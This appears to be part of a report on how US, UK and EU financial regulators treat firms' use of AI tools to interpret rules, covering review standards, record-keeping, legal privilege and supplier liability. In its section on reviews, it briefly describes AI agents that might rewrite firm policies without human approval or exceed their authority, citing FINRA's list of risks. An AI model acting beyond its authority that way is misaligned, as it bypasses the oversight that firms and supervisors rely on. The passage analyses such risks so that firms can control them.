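The letter covers only the regulatory returns of banks, building societies and designated investment firms, so it would not apply to an interpretation of a consumer disclosure rule. But the case for these checks may be even stronger there, because the PRA receives the figures in a return and can query an odd one, whereas nobody outside the $5 lender sees its conclusion that Regulation Z does not apply.

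### Compliance programmes and supervisory systems

Two general US duties apply to the same process. SEC Rule 206(4)-7 requires SEC-registered investment advisers to adopt and implement written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent breaches of the Investment Advisers Act and the SEC's rules under it. Advisers must also review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business.

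Both duties depend on interpretation, because a firm must decide what a rule requires before it can design a procedure to prevent breaches. The duties set a standard for the procedure's design, so a single breach does not prove that the design was unreasonable.

Suppose two advisers adopt the same mistaken policy. At the first, a lawyer read the rule and the SEC's published views, then chose a defensible reading that the SEC later rejected. At the second, an employee pasted a chatbot's answer into the policy. The first adviser has a much better argument that it designed its programme reasonably. The second would have to argue that asking the chatbot was enough, which would be very hard if the answer had skipped half of a sentence in the rule.

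An adviser can find wrong interpretations during the annual review, but only if someone rereads the rules. A review that just checked whether staff had followed the policy would have found nothing wrong at the $5 lender. Few advisers can reread every rule each year, so they could sensibly start with the interpretations that came from an AI tool and affect the most clients.

### How FINRA applies its rules to AI

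FINRA has mostly responded to AI by reminding brokers of their existing duties, both in its notice on generative AI and large language models (Regulatory Notice 24-09) and in its 2026 oversight report. Its rules are intended to be technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA considers it important for firms to work out how they will comply before they test or deploy generative AI.

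FINRA adds that, under Rule 3110, a firm relying on generative AI in its supervisory system "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its policies and procedures. A firm is plausibly relying on AI in this way when a compliance officer asks an AI assistant what a rule requires and writes the answer into the firm's supervisory procedures. The wording is permissive, but a firm that considered none of these factors would struggle to show that its system was reasonably designed.

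FINRA also suggests that firms have a formal process for approving uses of generative AI that involves business and technology experts. For a tool that interprets rules, the firm should add someone who knows the law. FINRA's other suggestions include testing the tool for accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. These are sensible, but a person checking a legal reading for errors has to work out the right answer first.

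FINRA names incorrect interpretation of rules as a risk but offers no specific control for it. The rest of its section on generative AI doesn't directly address asking a model what a rule requires, so a broker has to build its own process from the general suggestions.

### The FCA's examples and its statement on agents

The FCA also relies on existing rules. It says on its website that it does not plan extra regulations for AI, and it points firms to the Consumer Duty and its rules on senior managers' accountability, but it has promised practical examples. The trade publication FOW (2026) reported in June that the FCA was discussing with firms how they oversee AI systems, monitor outcomes and explain decisions, and that it wanted its examples to answer the most urgent questions.

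The FCA published the examples on 19 October 2026 and updated the page on 1 December. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas of focus:

- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers
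- governance and accountability
- operational resilience

None of these is specifically about interpreting rules, although the question fits under governance. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. A firm can also rely too heavily on a tool's answers, and changing supplier won't help if staff accept the new tool's answers without question.

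Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. This works only if a firm lists "deciding what rules require" as a separate use, because a firm that lists only "general office assistant" will compare the wrong thing. Firms have some reason to do this soon, as Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that supervision and enforcement will follow failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies.

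The FCA addressed AI agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for their regulatory obligations. A firm therefore can't blame an agent for misreading a rule, but it can't tell from that principle how much checking to do beforehand.

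The FCA also warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Mistakes about that boundary are more serious than misreading a single disclosure requirement, because a firm that wrongly concludes that a whole regime does not apply, as the $5 lender did, may build no controls for any of it.

### What a reviewer needs

Regulators and lawyers want people to oversee AI, but they often describe that oversight loosely. The FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* refers to "the right human oversight". The law firm Burges Salmon summarises another speech as calling for oversight "by the right humans". A lawyers' article on Mondaq warns that having a human in the loop does not by itself fix a poorly designed system. A firm needs a more exact standard to decide whether an approval counts as a review.

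For an interpretation, the review is meaningful if the reviewer has all of the following:

- **The rule text.** This includes the definitions and exceptions, even if the tool did not cite them.
- **Competence.** The reviewer knows this area of law well enough to notice what is missing.
- **Time.** The reviewer can read the text and think about the firm's facts before the deadline.
- **Authority to reject.** The reviewer can stop the policy or the launch, and won't suffer for doing so.
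- **A reason on file.** The reviewer writes down, in their own words, why the reading is right.

In this test, documentation and sign-off come from the PRA's letter, while competence and authority come from the US model risk guidance, where they are part of effective challenge. The test also includes access to the rule text and enough time to read it, because a reviewer without them can judge only whether an answer sounds right.

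Writing down the reason is useful even if nobody reads it later. To defend the $5 answer, a reviewer would have to write that the loans carry no finance charge and have no more than four instalments. A reviewer who writes that there is no finance charge is likely to wonder whether the $5 fee is one. Ticking a box marked "reviewed" would not prompt that question.

### Three reviews

The table applies the test to three arrangements a firm might describe as human oversight.

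| Requirement | Lawyer who checks sources | Officer who approves 80 answers a day | Agent that updates policies by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Reads the cited passage, perhaps not the definitions | Could open it, but seldom does | Retrieves it, but no person has to read it |
| Competence | Yes, if the lawyer knows this area | Probably varies across 80 questions | No reviewer |
| Time | Usually | No | No reviewer |
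| Authority to reject | Depends on the lawyer's role | Yes on paper | A person can only reverse the change later |
| Reason on file | Often just "source checked" | A tick or an initial | The agent's own explanation |

The lawyer comes closest to passing. Checking sources catches invented sections and withdrawn guidance but can miss a misreading of a real source, as in the $5 answer. A firm could ask the lawyer to read the rule and write down a provisional answer before opening the model's. This takes longer, but it keeps the model's argument from influencing the lawyer's first reading.

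If the compliance officer has to check 80 answers in an eight-hour day, each gets six minutes, even with no meetings or breaks. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, checking all 80 would take 20 hours, so telling the officer to be more careful won't solve the problem.

Sorting the questions might make the checking manageable. Suppose 60 of the 80 questions are only about where to find something, such as the current version of a form, and take two minutes each to check. The other 20 are about what a rule requires and get 15 minutes each. The total is seven hours, which is demanding but possible. The firm then depends on whoever does the sorting, because "Where is the exemption for four instalments?" looks like a search request, but the person asking has assumed that the exemption applies.

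An examiner could also count the officer's rejections to check whether the officer is catching errors. Suppose 3% of the answers are wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that a day's 80 answers contain no errors is about 9%, so one day without a rejection means little. The chance that a week's 400 answers contain none is about one in 200,000, or about 2% if the error rate is 1%. An officer who rejects nothing all week is therefore almost certainly missing errors, unless the tool's error rate is well below 1%.

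In the third arrangement, nobody reviews the policy before it takes effect. An agent might watch for rule changes, decide what each one means and rewrite the firm's policies overnight. In 2021 the PRA was worried that firms had built interpretations into their systems without adequate sign-off, and such an agent would in effect do this automatically. FINRA lists risks including that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, leave reasoning that is hard to trace, and lack the knowledge that specialised work requires.

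Common controls on agents may not stop an agent from changing a firm's policies without approval. The law firm Freshfields describes financial institutions that give each agent an identifier and require a person's approval before it contacts external systems. The identifier would show which agent had changed a policy. But the policy library is an internal system, so an agent could rewrite a lending policy without triggering the approval step.

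Reviewing changes afterwards is a weaker safeguard than approving them first. If the lender makes 400 loans a day and someone checks the agent's work every fifth working day, the lender could make 2,000 loans under a wrong policy before anyone notices. A firm could let the agent draft changes and require a qualified person to publish them. It might exempt trivial edits, but it can't identify those by length. If the CFPB changed "or" to "and" in the coverage test, the lender's four-instalment loans would fall outside Regulation Z, and an agent could mistake that change for a minor correction.

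Small firms may find it hardest to pass the test. Many investment advisers have only a few compliance staff, and the person who asks the AI tool may be the only one available to review its answer. Such a firm could save outside legal advice for interpretations that affect many customers or are hard to reverse, and accept using the tool for fewer questions.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

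The case for relying on existing rules is that they set out what a firm must achieve and let it choose the tools. The FCA argues that a principles-based approach focused on outcomes gives firms flexibility to adapt, and that this is the best way to support growth when technology changes quickly. The PRA's letter supports this argument because a bank can apply the letter's expectations unchanged to an AI-derived interpretation, even though the letter predates ChatGPT by more than a year. A rule written in 2023 to deal with invented citations might have led firms to concentrate on the easier part of the problem.

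The objection is that firms then have to guess how the rules apply to AI. Latham & Watkins found that firms welcomed the absence of AI-specific rules but struggled to see how the existing ones applied in new and untested scenarios. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced material relevant to AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate, legal tools and audience, so firms have to piece the material together. Some firms have held back from deploying AI tools because of uncertainty under the senior managers regime, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026.

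The FCA's main reply is its examples. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they shed little light on what the regulator expects.

The industry is divided on how far such guidance should go. Members of TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, wanted to know how existing frameworks apply to particular uses of AI, and some favoured non-binding, scenario-based examples. Others wanted any further clarification to address clearly defined problems backed by evidence. According to Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance, found the current framework a strong foundation but predicted that autonomous systems would put it under growing pressure.

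Defenders of neutral rules are right that the same principles apply whether a junior lawyer or a chatbot writes the first draft of an interpretation. The firm should document the interpretation, have a competent person approve it and revisit it when something changes. Critics are right that these principles don't specify how much checking is enough. Firms had less need to ask when a person wrote every interpretation, because someone had usually read at least part of the rule, but an AI tool can produce 80 interpretations a day that nobody has checked against the text.

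A supervisor could fill much of this gap with a worked example instead of a new rule. The compliance officer with 80 answers would be a good example, as long as the supervisor explained why the review fails and did not set an acceptable number of answers. If the FCA suggested 30 answers a day, firms would probably treat 30 as safe, even for questions that take an hour each.

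## Records, examiner access and legal privilege for AI conversations

AI conversations show how a firm reached an interpretation, but firms have less guidance on whether to keep them than on whether to keep a reviewer's written reason for adopting it. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical compliance officer at a broker who has ChatGPT draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the responses. FINRA's enforcement staff then accuse the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise the officer.

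It is unclear whether the records charge would succeed. As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether a prompt or its output is a record, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), an article by the law firm Duane Morris.

### What the record-keeping rules cover

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep, for at least three years, the communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such", including internal memoranda. The officer's conversation with a chatbot is a record under this provision only if typing a question into it counts as sending a communication. Brokers must also keep every version of their compliance and supervisory manuals until three years after they stop using them, so the officer's finished procedure is a record. FINRA Rule 4511 requires brokers to keep the records that FINRA and SEC rules call for, and sets a six-year period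 for FINRA records with no other specified period.

A prompt resembles an email asking a colleague for an opinion, which the broker would have to keep, but it also resembles a search query, which nobody receives. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, another law firm's guide, advises firms to classify prompt and output logs as records when they use them in supervision, recommendations or customer interactions. This is prudent but goes further than anything the SEC or FINRA has said.

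Investment advisers have a narrower duty. SEC Rule 204-2 requires them to keep communications on certain subjects, chiefly investment advice, orders and the movement of client money. A compliance officer's question about an advertising rule is on none of those subjects. But advisers must keep their compliance policies, and any records documenting the annual review of those policies, for five years. If an adviser uses an AI tool to carry out that review, the saved conversation may be one of those records.

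Guessing wrong could be expensive. The SEC's cases over "off-channel" communications, in which staff did business through unapproved messaging apps, led to more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. A compliance officer who consults a chatbot on a personal phone similarly leaves the firm without its own copy of the conversation, although the SEC's cases concerned messages between people.

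The SEC may clarify or remove the "business as such" wording. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that a proposal to do so was on the agency's agenda for October 2026. SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade body, argues in *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* that the record-keeping duty should focus on client-facing communications about investment advice or transactions. Under that version, the duty would almost certainly not cover an officer's private question about a rule.

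In the UK, the FCA requires firms to keep orderly records of their business and internal organisation that are sufficient for the FCA to monitor their compliance. Firms generally keep records of investment business for at least five years. A log of an AI conversation adds little for monitoring if the file already contains the rule text and a reviewer's own reasoning. If the AI's answer is the only reasoning the firm has, the FCA probably could not monitor compliance without a record of it.

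None of these rules applies to the lender with the $5 fee, because it is neither a broker nor an adviser. Regulation Z separately requires creditors to keep evidence of compliance for two years, but a lender that thinks the regulation does not apply has no such evidence. Its AI log only shows how it reached that conclusion.

### Why the model version matters

FINRA suggests that monitoring of generative AI "may include" storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version staff used and when. A broker that does neither breaks no specific rule, but the version is still worth recording because the firm may otherwise be unable to show what it relied on.

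Suppose an examiner asks in 2028 about an interpretation from 2026. The supplier may have withdrawn the 2026 model, or kept the product name and replaced the model behind it. If the firm asks the new version the same question and gets a different answer, nobody can tell whether the firm misreported the first answer or the model changed. Even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently a second time.

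The firm can't reconstruct the answer from a version number alone either. It would also need the exact prompt, any earlier messages in the same chat, the instructions its software added, and the passages the search retrieved, with their dates. If the document store held an old edition of a regulation, the retrieved passages would show that the store, rather than the model, caused the error.

Version records also help firms correct mistakes. If a firm discovers that one version of an AI tool tends to miss definitions in separate sections, it can list every interpretation that version produced and recheck those first. Without the records, it has to recheck every interpretation.

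### Two rulings on the same day

Legal privilege lets people withhold some relevant material from opponents and investigators. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine separately protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation.

On 10 February 2026 two federal courts reached opposite conclusions on whether these protections cover AI conversations. One case concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used the publicly available version of Claude to prepare reports on possible defences and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents in a search of his home.

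Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, explained a week later why the government could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. The conversations were also not confidential, because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic, Claude's developer, to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner had acted without instruction from his lawyers, and giving them the documents afterwards did not make the documents privileged. Any privileged information he had typed in also lost its protection. The work product claim failed because his lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

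The other case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, was an employment dispute in which Sohyon Warner represented herself. The companies she was suing asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) refused the request, holding that the material was work product and that a litigant without a lawyer may claim that protection. Patti described AI programs as "tools, not persons" and held that using ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because work product loses it only when someone discloses the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

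Differences between the cases explain much of this. Warner represented herself, so her preparation was the kind of thinking the work product doctrine protects. Her case was also civil, and the federal civil rules expressly protect material that a party prepares. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using a public AI tool waives work product protection, but Rakoff rejected the work product claim on other grounds. Rakoff and Patti disagree more clearly about what a chatbot is. Rakoff thought Heppner had shared his notes with a third party, while Patti thought Warner had used software.

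Another part of Patti's order may matter more to compliance departments. Patti let the companies withhold two internal investigation reports, one of them by their compliance counsel, because the investigators had prepared them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. A firm that asks an AI tool whether Regulation Z applies to a new loan is doing ordinary business, so work product protection is unlikely to cover the conversation even under Patti's more generous ruling. The firm would have to rely on attorney-client privilege, and Rakoff's reasoning is a serious obstacle to that claim.

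### Later rulings

Courts have since tended to protect AI conversations that litigants use to prepare their cases, but with conditions. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado federal court accepted in March that a self-represented plaintiff's AI work could be protected, but required him to name the tool. In June, the Texas Business Court extended work product protection to the ChatGPT conversations of a company principal who was not a lawyer. The plaintiff still had to disclose which discovery documents it had shared with the tool, according to *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026). A New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records on similar grounds (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026).

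A Florida federal court applied a stricter test on 21 October, in a defamation case that the Fontainebleau hotel brought against the rabbi Shmuley Boteach. Boteach wanted to protect all his AI conversations, but the court held that he had to prove, document by document, that he had prepared them for litigation (Crowell & Moring, *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2026). The court let the hotel have some of the chats because they might show whether he intended to harm it, according to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*. A regulator could similarly want a firm's prompts because they may show what staff believed when they adopted an interpretation of a rule.

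Expert witnesses have less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose documents for her. The district judge ruled that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. A firm that hires a consultant to defend an interpretation in court should make sure the consultant's prompts are saved.

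### Who asks, and on which system

Lawyers often advise firms to use a closed system, whose supplier is barred from training on the firm's inputs or disclosing them. This addresses Rakoff's point about confidentiality but not his point that no lawyer took part. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling extends to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?* takes the same view of employees who use a firm's licence without a lawyer's direction.

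The table gives a rough assessment of attorney-client privilege for a routine question about a rule.

| Who asks | Tool | Prospects for privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer, unprompted | Public chatbot | Very poor: no lawyer and no confidentiality |
| Compliance officer, unprompted | Firm's closed system | Poor: confidential, but still no lawyer |
| Compliance officer, at a lawyer's request | Firm's closed system | Arguable |
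| Lawyer preparing advice for the firm | Firm's closed system | Good |

The third row relies on Rakoff's remark that, had Heppner's lawyers told him to use Claude, it might "arguably" have functioned like a professional working as the lawyers' agent. That remark is too tentative to base a compliance programme on. The fourth row is less certain when the same person is both chief compliance officer and general counsel, because a court may have to decide whether that person was giving legal advice or running the compliance programme.

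In November 2025, the UK's Upper Tribunal drew a similar distinction between AI tools. Charlotin, who keeps a database of such rulings, quotes the tribunal as observing that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The tribunal did not see the same risk with closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot. Its remarks concerned lawyers who upload confidential documents, so they offer little help to a compliance officer who never consulted a lawyer.

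### What bank examiners can see

Examiners can ask for any AI conversation log a bank has, even if no rule required the bank to keep it. Federal law lets OCC examiners look into "all the affairs" of a national bank. The federal banking agencies have long maintained that this power extends to privileged documents, although some banks' lawyers dispute it.

Without 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gave a privileged document to its supervisor could lose the privilege against everyone else. Under that statute, a person who gives information to a federal banking agency, the CFPB, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege they could claim against others. For example, if a bank's lawyer uses a closed system to prepare advice on the $200 loans and the bank gives the whole conversation to the OCC, the bank can still refuse to give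 it to borrowers who later sue.

The statute only preserves a privilege that already exists. If a compliance officer had asked a public chatbot the same question, the conversation would probably never have been privileged, and giving it to the OCC would not make it privileged. Privilege protects communications rather than the underlying facts, so the borrowers can obtain the bank's policy and the facts about its loans whether or not the conversation is privileged.

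The SEC and FINRA are not on the list. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let a party waive privilege for one agency and keep it against everyone else. If a broker or adviser volunteers a privileged AI conversation in an examination, private claimants may be able to obtain it later, so the firm should settle the terms of disclosure with its lawyers first.

### Five prompts

Suppose two lenders plan the same $200 loans with the $5 fee, and each asks its AI tool five questions. Both logs contain four cautious answers that Regulation Z probably applies, followed by a permissive answer that it does not. Each lender adopts the fifth answer.

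| Prompt | First lender asks | Second lender asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether Regulation Z applies | Whether Regulation Z applies |
| 2 | Which words bring the loans in | Whether four instalments are enough for an exemption |
| 3 | Whether a smaller fee would change the answer | Whether calling it a "service fee" would change the answer |
| 4 | Whether the fee counts even without interest | Whether competitors who don't disclose are wrong |
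| 5 | Whether the regulation applies if the lender drops the fee and charges nothing else | For confirmation of its decision that the loans are exempt |

The first lender then drops the fee. Its loans now have no finance charge and only four instalments, so they fall outside the general coverage test and the fifth answer is right. The log is good evidence of care because it shows the lender learned what the problem was and changed the product.

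The second lender keeps the fee. Its loans stayed the same from the first prompt to the fifth while the wording changed, and the last prompt announced a decision of the kind most models agree with. An examiner could establish this in a few minutes by comparing the prompts with the loan contract. The log is also proof that the lender was warned four times, which could matter if someone later has to decide whether the breach was wilful.

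Many real logs will be harder to interpret. An officer might ask the same neutral question five times out of caution and get four cautious answers and one permissive one. Repeating a question makes it more likely that at least one answer will be wrong, so the permissive answer is poor evidence that the loans are exempt, though it could still be correct, for instance if the other four omitted an exception. The officer's best protection is a note made at the time that explains from the text of the rule why the four cautious answers were wrong, which nobody could honestly write for the $5 fee.

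A Delaware contract case suggests that keeping only the last AI conversation can go badly for a firm. Krafton, a video game company, had bought a studio and owed its sellers up to $250 million if sales were high enough. In March 2026 the Court of Chancery found that Krafton had breached the purchase agreement by dismissing three executives without cause and seizing control of the studio, according to *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026).

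According to the Delaware court's opinion, a colleague warned Krafton's chief executive that dismissing the executives for cause would probably not remove the payment. He then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He kept asking, and ChatGPT produced a strategy, most of which Krafton followed over the next month. At trial he admitted deleting relevant conversations, including the one with the discouraging answer. The judge knew about that answer because the chief executive had complained about it to the colleague in a Slack message.

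Privilege would not let the second lender disclose its prompts selectively either. If a lawyer had run all five prompts and the lender produced the last one in court to show good faith, the judge could order it to produce the other four. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that deliberately discloses part of a privileged record may have to disclose the rest on the same subject where fairness requires it.

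## Who answers for tools bought from outside suppliers

Financial rules let a firm outsource a task, but the legal duty behind it stays with the firm. The firm therefore answers to its supervisor for an interpretation even if it came from a supplier's AI tool, and for the AI conversations that led to it, which are often stored on the supplier's servers.

### What outsourcing rules ask for

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC state in joint guidance (2023) that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate soundly and obey the law. FINRA set out the same principle for brokers in 2005, when they were already outsourcing legal and compliance work, and reminded them of it in *Regulatory Notice 21-29* (2021).

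In the UK, the FCA's rules keep a firm fully responsible for its regulatory obligations when it outsources an important function, and the PRA sets further detailed expectations for banks and insurers. Regulators can also fine a manager personally for weak oversight of a supplier, as they did a former TSB executive. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, likewise keeps financial firms fully responsible when they buy technology services.

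The table gives the main points at each stage. DORA is law and the UK regime mixes rules with expectations, while the US guidance and FINRA's notice do not bind firms.

| Source | Before purchase | In the contract | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2023) | Research the supplier in proportion to the risk; record what it would not disclose | Audit rights, notice of significant changes, liability limits in proportion to the possible loss | Review the supplier's performance; test the bank's own controls |
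| FINRA notice (2021) | Ask whether the supplier can meet the relevant rules, and whether the broker has the expertise to judge | Notice of system changes that materially affect the broker; access to records for regulators | Monitor the accuracy and quality of the supplier's work |
| UK outsourcing rules | Check the supplier's ability and capacity; assess how important the function is | Access for the firm, its auditors and regulators; terms for leaving | Keep enough expertise in-house to supervise the supplier |
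| DORA | Assess whether the service supports a critical or important function, and the risk of depending on one supplier | Service description, data locations and termination rights; fuller audit rights for important functions | Keep a register of technology contracts and an exit plan for important functions |

Whether a chatbot subscription counts as outsourcing depends on how the firm uses it. In the UK, outsourcing means having a supplier do something the firm would otherwise do itself. Unlike a word processor, a tool that decides which rules apply comes close to fitting that definition. The PRA also expects banks to assess the risks of supplier arrangements that aren't outsourcing. Under the US guidance, a third-party relationship can exist without a contract or payment, so even a compliance officer's free chatbot account could count if the officer uses it for the bank's work.

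FINRA's notice gives an example of purchased software that applied a rule wrongly. Brokers must disclose their mark-up on certain bond trades, measured from the prevailing market price, and the rules set an order in which to look for that price. One supplier's program skipped brokers' own recent trades, even though they were available, and used sources further down the order. FINRA recorded this as the brokers' failure to test the program.

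In another example, FINRA disciplined firms that had not checked suppliers' data feeds. The feeds had missed the firms' earlier roles in selling companies' shares to the public, so the firms' research reports on those companies lacked required disclosures. Similarly, if the lender with the $5 fee had bought its wrong reading from a supplier, it would still owe its borrowers the missing disclosures.

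### What a firm can't check

A firm can meet many of these expectations for an AI model. It can research the developer's finances and security, read the contract, control who uses the tool and test the answers. But four of the usual checks don't work well on a general-purpose model:

- **Inspecting the design.** The firm can't see what text the model learned from, so it can't find out whether a mistaken article about finance charges was in it.
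- **Auditing the work.** Suppliers often provide a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses controls such as security. A clean report doesn't show that the model reads Regulation Z correctly.
- **Testing changes in advance.** A developer may update the model behind a chat service before customers can test the new version. Developers often let software customers stay on a dated version, but only until they retire it.
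- **Requiring a repair.** Bank contracts often oblige a supplier to fix problems that an audit finds. A single customer is unlikely to get a developer to retrain a model because it misreads one definition.

The 2023 guidance covers cases where a supplier won't share information or change its standard contract. The bank should document the gap, understand the risk it creates and consider using other information, adding controls or changing supplier. The best extra control is still to have a competent person read the rule, even if the bank knows little about the model.

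The third-party guidance matters more for these tools than for a credit model because the 2026 model risk guidance from the OCC and the other agencies excludes generative AI. That guidance includes advice on validating suppliers' products.

Banks have trouble getting information even from suppliers that specialise in banking. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports regulators' concern that core service providers, which run banks' main systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence. A small bank has even less leverage over an AI developer that also sells to many other industries.

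### The proposed US replacement

On 11 September 2026, the banking agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a shorter text. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December and that the agencies will withdraw the existing guidance only when the new version is final.

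Under the banking agencies' proposed guidance, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). But the agencies would drop the long lists of factors for contracts and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Examiners would have more reason to defer to a bank that considered how staff would use an AI assistant than to one that considered only its price.

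Two details could lead banks to overlook AI tools that interpret rules. The agencies would define a higher-risk relationship partly by whether its disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law. A tool can misread Regulation Z while running without disruption, so a bank that takes "disruption" literally could rate it as low risk. Banks could also leave low-risk suppliers out of their inventories. Examples of these suppliers include those providing clerical help and legal advice, so an AI assistant that does a little of both might never be listed.

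The FDIC is working with trade groups on a standards body to help certify that banks' suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Certification could spare thousands of banks from sending the same questionnaire to the same developer. But it would probably cover only a supplier's general practices, so each bank would still have to check how the tool interprets the rules.

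### What developers, regtech vendors and law firms promise

A firm can get an AI-derived interpretation of a rule from a model developer, from a regtech vendor whose product uses the developer's model, or from a law firm that used a model and signed the advice. The legal consequences of the same error about Regulation Z would be very different depending on which of them supplied it.

Developers promise the least. Under a January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, customers must evaluate whether outputs suit their use, including whether a person should review them, and accept that they should independently check any factual assertion before relying on it. The duty to evaluate outputs covers legal conclusions as well as factual assertions, so it would apply even if a lender argued that "Regulation Z does not apply" is a legal conclusion. In its consumer terms, which would usually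 govern an employee's personal account, Anthropic also warns that outputs may not always be accurate.

Developers also limit their liability. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms, records a liability cap in Anthropic's commercial terms and lists an update on 11 May 2026, so a customer should check which version applies. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause from Cohere, another developer, that excludes indirect losses and limits each side's total liability to the customer's fees for the twelve months before the claim.

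OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A regtech vendor that sells tailored interpretations of rules without involving a lawyer might breach such a term. The vendor's customers would then depend on a product that the AI developer could cut off.

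Regtech vendors can more easily promise accuracy than AI developers can, because they choose the documents and can test a narrow product. But some software suppliers pass on the developer's accuracy warning to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, that repeats the warning and binds the customer to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. A firm that signs such a contract accepts terms that Anthropic, a company it has never dealt with, can change later.

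A law firm owes its client reasonable care, and using AI does not lower that standard. Under the model ethics rules that most US states follow, a lawyer may not limit malpractice liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A law firm may therefore agree on a cap with a large bank that has its own lawyers, but it usually can't ask a small lender without lawyers to accept one.

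| Supplier | Accuracy | Legal advice | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Customer must check | Not offered; policies may restrict it | Commonly capped, in Cohere's case at a year's fees |
| Regtech vendor | Whatever the contract promises, which may be nothing | Usually disclaimed | Usually capped, but more open to negotiation |
| Law firm | Reasonable care in what it signs | The service itself | Malpractice claim, with limits on advance caps |

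### Whom the lender could sue

Suppose the lender refunds the $100,000 in fees and spends another $150,000 on lawyers and corrections. With correct advice, it could have kept the fees but would have spent $10,000 on disclosures, at perhaps 50 cents a loan. Its loss is therefore $250,000 less $10,000, or $240,000.

In the running example, the lender asked a general-purpose model directly, so the developer is the only supplier it could pursue. The lender would probably recover nothing. A contract claim requires a broken promise, and the developer did not promise a correct answer. A claim for negligent misrepresentation generally requires justified reliance, which is hard to show because the lender agreed to check the output independently. Product liability law mainly compensates for injury and damaged property, and US courts often refuse to extend it to purely financial loss.

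The cap would limit even a good claim. If the lender paid $1,200 a month for the tool, a cap of one year's fees is $14,400, or 6% of its loss. Cohere's wording bases the cap on fees in the twelve months before the claim, so if an error takes years to surface, a lender that cancelled its subscription two years before claiming might find that the cap is zero. US courts generally enforce such caps between businesses. ConductAtlas notes that in the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act may limit how far a supplier can rely on one.

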